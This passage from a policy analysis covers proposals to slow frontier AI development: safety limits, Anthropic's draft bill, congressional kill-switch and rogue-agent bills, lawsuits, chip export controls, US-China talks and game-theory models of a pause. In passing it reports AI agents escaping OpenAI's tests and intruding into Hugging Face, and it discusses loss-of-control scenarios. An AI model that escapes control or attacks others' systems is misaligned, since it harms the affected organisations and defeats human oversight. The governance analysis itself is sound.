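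According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate. That objection matters less for a safety limit, since an inaccurate model can still be dangerous. Microsoft's AI chief raised the difficulty of comparing labs, which Pachocki had already conceded.

Perplexity is also a poor match for OpenAI's first principle. It ranks models against one another but doesn't provide a human level from which to measure how far a superintelligence exceeds people, so someone would have to choose that level by other means.

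Enforcement is the least developed part of the proposal. Pachocki set no first limit or date, and he described an industry standard rather than a law. Altman suggested that labs could discuss the idea as part of the standards they had agreed to develop under the White House Accord. Labs that adopted a limit together would face the same antitrust problem as any private agreement on pace. If a government adopted the limit, an independent tester could run every developer's model on a secret set of text. The tester would need to see the probabilities each model gives to each token, which is more access than ordinary customers get.

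Perplexity might be more useful as a trigger for Amodei's waiting period than as a limit. A large fall in perplexity would start the waiting period automatically, and separate tests would have to identify models that had improved mainly through post-training.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator ends up serving the industry it is supposed to control. In October 2025, David Sacks, who was then advising Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing it by spreading fear. He questioned the company's motives again in June 2026, after it suggested a temporary slowdown. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*, he complains that Anthropic warns of catastrophe but races ahead anyway: "you want the government to save us from... you".

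Amodei acknowledged in September that his advocacy had led to such accusations. A racing company may sincerely want common rules, as Bueno de Mesquita argued, which weakens the charge of inconsistency. But a sincerely proposed rule can still be unfair. A law that made only the leader wait would help Anthropic catch up if it were behind and hurt it most if it were ahead. A bill's baseline is therefore a better guide to whom the bill serves than its sponsors' motives are.

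Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its essays are. In October, the company circulated a draft bill, described in The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The bill would have allowed a model to be suspended only if there was an imminent threat that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped control would cause more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the Commerce Department could have sought a suspension, and it would have had to ask a federal judge in Washington.

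The July attack on Hugging Face would probably not have met this standard, since it killed nobody and there is no sign that it threatened damage on that scale. The draft is hard to reconcile with Amodei's November principles, under which testers could block a model before an emergency was imminent. An Anthropic spokesperson called the draft's policies "sensible".

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who agrees with many of the five principles, says this draft is the only federal bill that Anthropic has supported. He predicts the company will keep opposing strong legislation. Amodei has promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities. As a test, Bullock proposes writing the bill the essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it. Nobody had done this by early December.

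### What the rules would cost small companies

Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, who shares The American Conservative's worry that only large companies could afford the rules. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.2% of a $10 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one.

A law that covered only companies spending more than $1 billion would exempt the second firm. This is one of the main advantages that Ball and Ramakrishnan claim for their trigger. It doesn't fully answer Le Pogam, because a growing company would still face a jump in costs when it passed the threshold. If it had to spend as much on evaluation as Anthropic plans to, at least $200 million a year, that could take a fifth of a $1 billion budget. Legislators could make the duties increase gradually with spending, but a dangerous developer that spent little would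 then escape most of them.

### Who would check the regulator

Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but doesn't discuss aligning the officials who could shut it down. An official might block one company to help another, or be lenient with a company that pleased the president.

The government already has some of this power. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The company halted access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July, a day after the government lifted the restrictions. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026) reports that the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu found it embarrassing that the department had to resort to an export law. The episode shows that officials can interrupt access within days. It also suggests that a dedicated law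 could restrain officials by setting out when they may act and how a company can appeal.

The October draft would have let a judge decide whether to block a model. That protects companies from arbitrary orders, but a hearing takes time and most judges know little about AI. As a compromise, an agency could be allowed to block a model for a few weeks but need a court's approval to extend the order.

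### Federal law and the states

Federal law can override state law, a power called preemption. In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed using it to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei argued in an article that the proposal was "too blunt" because it offered no federal plan to replace the state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*.

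In his November essay, he says federal law should mainly set minimum requirements, so that states could go further in most areas. He would also keep existing liability, so a company that followed the new rules could still have to pay for harm it caused through carelessness. Zvi agrees with him on both points. But Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

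The best argument for a single national rule is that states may define the same terms differently. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315, alongside the laws in California and New York. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that even similar compute thresholds could cover a model in one state and not in another, depending on what each state counts as training. A federal law could fix the definitions and still let states impose stricter duties. Companies would then have to meet the strictest duties. That is a real burden, but it would fall on only a handful of very large firms if the law covers only frontier models.

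### The bills before Congress

In early December, Congress still had several AI bills to consider. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes most of them.

| Bill | What it would do | Whether it could slow a developer |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Require audits and assessments according to a company's revenue and resources | Yes, if the commerce secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
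| AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to suspend or shut down advanced systems | In an emergency |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents | Not directly |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until federal rules exist | Yes |

The FRONTIER Act is the closest to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, although its compute threshold makes it a hybrid. It would create a senior AI security official in the Commerce Department who could license independent assessors. A company that defied an order to stop could face civil or criminal penalties. The Act's imminent-risk standard would limit its use for pacing, since pacing means acting before a danger is imminent.

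The Kill Switch Act would require companies to plan their responses to incidents, from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. It would have been relevant in July, when OpenAI had to find and shut down related models, but a plan has no effect until somebody decides to use it.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Amodei. Their definition of superintelligence includes systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". This would make the measurement problem extreme, because today's models already exceed people at some tasks and fail at others. The temporary pause would depend less on the definition, but it would bind only American developers.

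John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have also drafted a Senate bill on catastrophic risks. All these bills lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January. The new Democratic majorities could quickly reintroduce them, but they would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

### The suit to halt development

Some opponents of the race have gone to court instead. On 12 November, four non-profit organisations filed a suit asking a Californian court to stop five leading developers (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). The four are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI (Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

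According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), the plaintiffs are asking for an immediate injunction that would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. The companies could keep selling their existing models. This limit would be much stricter than Amodei's or OpenAI's because it would allow no further progress in capability.

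The plaintiffs argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems. They rely partly on the companies' own words, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also claim they have had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat. They couldn't sue under this law without some injury of this kind.

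An executive's estimate is evidence that the company knew of a danger, but it doesn't establish that training a particular model is illegal. The plaintiffs have a stronger case based on past attacks on other organisations' computers. Athrappully reports that they cite a state law that stops developers from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm it causes. Even a judge who accepted these arguments might order better safeguards but refuse to stop companies from developing a whole technology.

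An injunction would also be difficult to supervise. The court would have to decide what "more capable" means, and the companies could improve a model in many small ways that are hard to compare. The order would bind only the five defendants, so other developers could catch up. Its main advantage is that it would limit all five at once without an agreement among them, which would avoid the antitrust problem in *Buist v. Anthropic*.

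Some states are also asking courts to limit OpenAI alone. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that Florida asked a judge in September to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October over harm to ChatGPT users, and want the court to bar it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. In response to Florida, OpenAI said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". It has an obvious interest in saying so, but an order against OpenAI alone would leave its rivals free to overtake it.

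## Chip export controls: slowing a rival to gain time

American laws on AI developers don't stop Chinese developers from catching up. Since October 2022, the United States has also tried to slow Chinese companies by restricting their access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. This is the longest-running policy aimed at the race between states, so it offers the best evidence on whether a government can gain time by slowing a rival.

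### What the controls withhold

The Commerce Department grades chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly how many trillion operations a chip can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 16,000.

The controls on machines limit the chips China can make. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print tiny circuits on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and it can't sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older machines and print the same layer several times. Kyle Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that this severely reduces the number of usable chips and raises the cost of each.

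A government can withhold chips more easily than software, because few companies make chips and a frontier developer needs hundreds of thousands of them, while anyone can copy a file. The export order against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026 applied only to foreigners, but the company couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the Chinese developer Z.ai published an open-weight model the next day and promoted it as available across borders.

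### Four years of changing rules

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for China's Huawei and kept EUV machines out of China. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to all of China, and it added more controls a year later. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the purpose had changed by then, from preventing the misuse of AI in general to slowing China down.

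In December 2025, Trump reversed part of this policy by letting Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is from the Hopper generation, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists conditions on the sales, including that Nvidia could ship no more than half as many of the chips to China as to American customers, and that the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. By 11 May, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

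An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at its peak. At 40% of that rate, 880,000 H200s working together would take just over three days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several American laws and bills.

But few of these chips reached Chinese data centres. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been "minimal exports". China was discouraging purchases to help its own chipmakers. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that China began admitting H200s case by case in August, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland. In the American government, by contrast, Kessler pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to The Information's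 *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

Financial Express, citing Reuters, reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, which show $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. Spread over 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, for chips that normally cost tens of thousands of dollars. Either Nvidia hadn't yet recorded most of them as sold, or the number is wrong. On 17 November, the company said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China but didn't explain why.

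### Closing the rental loophole

Until November 2026, a Chinese developer that couldn't buy a restricted chip could often rent one in another country. The Commerce Department had long advised that providing computing power was a service and fell outside the export rules. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models this way in Southeast Asia.

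A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this limit equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Under the same assumptions as before, 750 chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so nobody could pretrain a frontier model without exceeding it.

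The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work. A company could still rent 700 chips at each of many separate sites, enough to serve customers or run small experiments. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must obtain records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. The rule therefore depends on foreign companies investigating their own clients.

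The restriction on remote access may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department had earlier backed a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

In early December, congressional leaders agreed to add three more bills to the annual defence act. The table is based on Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, published on 4 December.

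| Bill | What it would do | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips | Licensed sales of older chips |
| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Who is using a chip that hasn't moved |
| MATCH Act | Seek matching limits on chipmaking machines from allies, then impose American limits on foreign companies | Servicing of restricted machines, with American permission |

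A few days earlier, Lau and colleagues had described the first bill's ban as permanent. The difference matters because, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, Trump has suggested selling Blackwells to China in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. If the United States always sold China chips that were a fixed number of years old, it would limit both how far China could fall behind and how far it could catch up.

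### How much compute China has

Anthropic cites an analysis of production plans which found that Huawei would make only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These figures don't measure the compute gap between Chinese and American developers, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Chinese developers also use chips from other Chinese makers, Nvidia chips they already own, and chips they rent or smuggle. Another study cited in Anthropic's paper estimates that if the United States tightened the controls, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector.

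We can convert such ratios into time. Suppose both countries' compute doubles every six months, as it does in Gan's model. A country with half as much compute is then six months behind, and one with a quarter is 12 months behind. In general,

lag in months = 6 × log₂(leader's compute ÷ follower's compute)

| Leader's compute compared with the follower's | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months |
| 4 times | 12 months |
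| 11 times | 21 months |
| 25 times (Huawei's 4%) | 28 months |

The elevenfold ratio fits the lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic thinks tighter controls could secure. The formula also suggests that smuggled chips would shorten the lead only slowly. If smuggling doubled China's compute, China would gain only six months. But the formula includes only chips, and a country can also catch up by copying its rival's methods.

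Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. Anthropic reports that federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 60,000 chips. Prosecutions cover only detected smuggling, so they give a minimum at best. In November the department also blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

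### How far behind Chinese models are

The usual measure of the gap is the number of months between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the lag at six to seven months, within the AI Futures Project's range of four to eight. It estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't closely follow American labs.

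These estimates could be too low or too high. A model trained on an American model's answers may do well on familiar tests but worse on unfamiliar work, so test scores could make the gap look too small. Release dates can also make it look too small, because American companies use some models internally before they sell them. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months, so a lag counted from its release would leave those months out. But Chinese developers may also have stronger models that they haven't released, which would make the real gap smaller than it looks.

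Chinese developers release the weights of many of their best models, so the lag also roughly indicates when dangerous capabilities might become available to anyone. If they lag by six or seven months, defenders have about that long to prepare for a capability before people can download a model that has it and remove the safeguards. Anthropic thinks Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models private, in which case open-weight models may fall further behind.

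### What the gap says about the controls

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls failed, citing the narrowing of the gap during three years of tightening restrictions. They add that in late 2024 Chinese open-weight models had under 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many models, and that in 2026 they had about 61% of use among the top models. But these models are cheap or free, so their popularity doesn't show that they match frontier models.

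We can't judge from the gap alone whether the controls worked. A narrowing gap might have closed altogether without them, and a gap could also persist because Chinese companies have less money. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, whereas Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. To separate the two causes, we would need to know how Chinese developers would have done with the same budgets and unrestricted chips.

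Chinese executives often say that chip controls hold them back. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the chip bans were. Anthropic treats such statements as confirmation that the controls work, and dismisses Chinese officials' claims that the controls are futile as attempts to influence American policy. But executives who want to buy the chips also have a reason to stress how badly they need them. Chan is probably right that the controls have slowed China in the near term but are unlikely to stop it, though nobody has measured how many months of the present gap they explain.

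### A lead as time to spend

Supporters of the controls argue that a larger lead would let the leader be careful. Anthropic warns that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to skip safety measures before release, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. The Indian Express notes that Amodei, who wants any slowdown to keep China behind, supports limiting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

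The assurance game from the first section shows how this could work. In that game, a country got 1 if it held back while its rival raced, and 2 if both raced. Suppose chip controls kept a racing China so far behind that holding back alone was worth 2.5 to the United States. Restraint would then be the better choice whether China raced (2.5 rather than 2) or held back (4 rather than 3). In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change would remove the fear of falling behind but not the temptation to race, since racing against a restrained China would still be worth 4 rather than 3. The model of Armstrong and colleagues also lends some support to the controls, at least when teams can see one another's capabilities.

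However, while the United States as a whole has a lead over China, its companies decide individually whether to slow down, and they are often only a few months apart. Chip controls don't address this domestic race. If Anthropic had a two-year lead over every Chinese company and a two-month lead over OpenAI, it would still risk losing first place by waiting three months. The country can use its lead to slow down only if something holds back all its leading developers together, such as a law of the kind Amodei proposes.

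The United States may not need a much larger lead before it can slow down. ChinaTalk compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. If following American labs saves them about six months, and American labs held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose about six months of models to learn from. The gap might then stay roughly the same. According to ChinaTalk, limits on compute or on automated research would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it.

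This argument is more reassuring about the rivalry than about safety, because delaying a release doesn't slow research inside the company. The gap might also be less stable if American labs stopped for longer, since Chinese labs make discoveries of their own.

### What the critics say

Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, compares chips to satellites. In 1998, Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising them as free of the rules. The former congressman fears the same result with chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

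Chan agrees that the controls pushed China into an all-out effort to make its own chips. Chinese chips had nearly 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had at least 90% before 2023. But market share is a poor measure of strength here, because if China imported no chips, its makers would have 100% of the market even if its developers had very little compute. Feith (2026), who testified to the Senate in June, argues that the best Chinese chips are falling further behind American ones. Huawei can almost double its shipments and still lose ground if Nvidia grows faster.

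Export controls may slow China now but make it harder to slow later. Chan reports that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, though commercial use is probably years away. The eventual independence of China's chip industry matters less if dangerous AI arrives before then, but if dangerous AI takes 15 years to arrive, the United States may have given up its influence too early.

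A second criticism is that chip controls do not address the copying of knowledge. By ChinaTalk's estimates, stopping China from following American labs would roughly double the gap. Better protection against theft and distillation might therefore gain about as much time as a large change in chip supply. The two policies partly overlap, because developers need chips to train on copied answers, and Anthropic argues that a chip shortage would make distillation harder. Chan warns that distillation doesn't fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers also publish real advances.

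The controls can also intensify the rivalry they are meant to manage. A day after the November rule was released, China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. In the assurance game, the controls make the United States less afraid of being overtaken, but some of that benefit could be lost if China takes them as evidence that the United States wants to win rather than wait. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* as calling Amodei's slowdown proposal an attempt to "curb China's AI development". China could reasonably suspect the same of any plan that begins by cutting off its chips.

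### Whether anyone has spent the lead

By early December 2026, American companies had used a few weeks of the lead for delays, and the government had used none of it. OpenAI did not cite the chip controls as the reason for its pauses, nor did Anthropic for its six-week delay.

Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Trump rejected calls for a slower pace by saying that "whoever wins AI wins". On that view, the United States must keep its lead and can never safely use it to slow down, however long the lead becomes.

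Supporters of the controls have often wanted to win the race as well as gain time. In a January 2025 essay, Amodei defended the controls as a way to keep democracies at the forefront, and wrote that American companies would still need better models. In Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. The lead would normally shrink if the United States were using it to develop AI more cautiously.

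Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, four months after that paper, so his view of how to use the lead may have changed. A government also needs a lead before it can use one to slow down, and the controls preserve that option. But after four years of controls, the claim that a longer lead would make American developers more cautious is still mostly a prediction. The evidence so far fits the critics' view better, since spending on faster progress reached record levels over the same period.

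### Whether China is running the same race

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. They want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government services, and to build robots and other machines that use it. Chinese labs work hard on efficiency, partly because they are short of chips. For example, many of their models activate only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the computing needed to run them.

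Graylin and Rosenwasser see China's reluctance to buy H200s as the clearest sign that it isn't sprinting towards AGI, because a country that wanted the strongest models above all else would take the better chip. This is good evidence about the government's priorities in 2026, but a government planning for a long race might also accept weaker chips for a few years to end its dependence on a rival. Not all Chinese companies share the government's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to achieve AGI, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the potential effect of American chips "huge, really huge".

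If Chan is right, the United States could slow down with less risk of losing its lead at the frontier, and would have less need for chip controls to protect that lead. The controls would also do less to hold China back in the race it cares about, which is adopting AI. A hospital or factory can often use a model that is six months old, and every gain in efficiency lets China run more of these models on the chips it has. The controls would still limit how many people and machines the models could serve, so they could slow adoption without changing when China reaches a dangerous capability.

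China might also change course if American models began to give their owners a decisive military or scientific advantage. Its labs already train models near the frontier, and it could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong much faster than it could build a new chip industry.

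## Talks between the United States and China, and proposals for a treaty

Chip controls slow AI development in China without its consent, but slowing it in both China and the United States would take an agreement. The two governments resumed talks about AI in 2026. By early December they had agreed to warn each other about accidents and to keep talking, but neither had promised to limit how fast it develops AI.

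### What the two governments have agreed

An earlier attempt at talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. But that November, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

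Trump and Xi revived the subject in Beijing in May 2026, and their trade negotiators took it over. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng had held a first session by late September, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The two governments announced the results when Xi visited Washington that month. The White House statement, quoted in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for reporting incidents, while China's version called it a dialogue about AI. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind and wrote that Xi liked the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry would say only that it "respects the US side's wording". The difference is harmless in a dialogue, but a treaty limiting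 superintelligence would need a word for systems far beyond human ability, and the American government now uses "super intelligence" for chatbots too.

The incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If the agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face, China might have mistaken this for an attack by the American government. A quick warning through the channel could have stopped it from retaliating. But OpenAI began investigating three days after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, and until then the American government would have had nothing to report.

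Bessent has suggested that the dialogue could cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and follow up, the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process".

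According to Bessent, the presidents agreed at their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, that people must always take part in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. China's account mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that nobody has explained whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. Even a precise agreement would govern only how armies use AI, so both countries could go on developing it as fast as before.

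The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. The promise is still notable because he had said in September that AI needed no guardrail except a smart president. He and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

One advantage of having trade officials run the dialogue is that they meet often and have authority to make deals. In a May commentary, Fudan University expected them to steer the talks towards export controls and the governance of models. The United States could then offer chips in exchange for Chinese restraint, but this would be risky because China would keep the chips if the deal collapsed.

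### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its members to sign a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

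1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail concerns the models, and the second and third place duties on companies. None directly limits how fast anyone can develop AI. The first might do so indirectly if read strictly, because a developer that couldn't show it was in control would have to wait, but the compact doesn't yet specify who would judge this. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, was due to publish draft standards before the Miami summit.

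The institute's expertise may be Britain's main contribution. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the institute's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the institute's. But Britain can't bind the countries that are racing. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while China wants the United Nations to have a central role. Even if both countries wanted a compact, they might disagree about who should run it.

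### When a state would choose to pause

Critics of a treaty argue that each state is better off racing no matter what the other does. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, has warned that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models the conditions under which a purely self-interested state would pause.

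The model has two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, and each can race towards superintelligence or pause. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its superintelligence. A pausing state takes every precaution, which slows it down, but it can still win. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). A catastrophe is worth −*C* to both states, and *C* can be greater than 1 because the harm of extinction would exceed the benefit of winning.

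The odds in this simplified version are invented. Two equally capable states, A and B, each win half the time if both race or neither does. If only one races, it wins 90% of the time. The winner takes everything, so *W* is 1.

| What the states do | Payoff to A |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 |
| A races, B pauses | 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*) = 0.765 − 0.135*C* |
| A pauses, B races | 0.1 − 0.135*C* |
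| Both race | 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15*C* = 0.425 − 0.15*C* |

If *C* is below about 2, A does better by racing even when B pauses. B is in the same position, so both race. If *C* is between about 2 and 22, A does best by copying B, which makes this an assurance game. If *C* is above 22, A pauses whatever B does. Roussel and colleagues call these three situations preemption, trust and safe harmony.

In the fourth situation, subversion, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard doesn't. Suppose the frontrunner wins 95% of the time if both states do the same thing, but only 60% of the time if it pauses alone, and that *C* is 3. Against a racing laggard, the frontrunner gets 0.42 by pausing and 0.36 by racing, so it pauses. Against a paused frontrunner, the laggard gets 0.16 by racing and 0.05 by pausing, so it races. Opponents of an American pause expect China to behave much like this laggard. A treaty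 therefore has to make restraint worthwhile for the state that is behind, which has less to lose from a reckless attempt.

So a moratorium can be in both states' interest if they fear a catastrophe enough. It also helps if the winner's advantage, *W*, is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7 in the example with equal states, the harm from a catastrophe needed to make a mutual pause stable falls from about 2 to 1.1. Uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence has a similar effect, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would win.

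The result depends heavily on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk in the same example is 5%, a mutual pause is stable only if *C* is at least 8. The result also depends on what leaders believe. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, argues that fear of losing control is rising and cites polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But voters don't make this decision, and in Shenzhen Trump called the technology "almost completely good". If he means it, his *C* is probably too low for the model to predict a pause.

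In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a larger prize for the winner makes states race. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that if the winner would gain a decisive advantage, as the case for racing assumes, racing also becomes more dangerous, because a rival that expects permanent defeat has a reason to attack first.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) discuss three risks: war, being overtaken, and losing control of AI. War could start because two countries can count each other's missiles but can't easily measure each other's AI, so both may expect to win. One side may also have secretly hacked the other's weapons. If a state feared that AI would soon let its rival find its nuclear submarines, it might strike early in a crisis. Some analysts doubt that AI could ever find them, but the fear alone could be enough to prompt a strike.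 The paper adds that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, so the United States could provoke the race it fears.

### Three designs for restraint

Proposals for restraint between states differ in how much the states must agree on in advance.

| Design | What it limits | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | A joint inspection body and national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, with force as a last resort |
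| Deterrence by sabotage | Any attempt to dominate through AI | Each state's spies | Sabotage, then cyberattacks or strikes on data centres |
| Limits in steps | At first only secrecy, later the pace | Each other's experts, later inspectors | The other side suspends its own restraint |

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published the most detailed draft treaty for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and post-training above 10²³. The first limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the American laws, so developers could not repeat the training of today's frontier models. People could still use many existing AI systems. Any group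 of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be kept at a registered and monitored site. At the rate assumed in the previous section, 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

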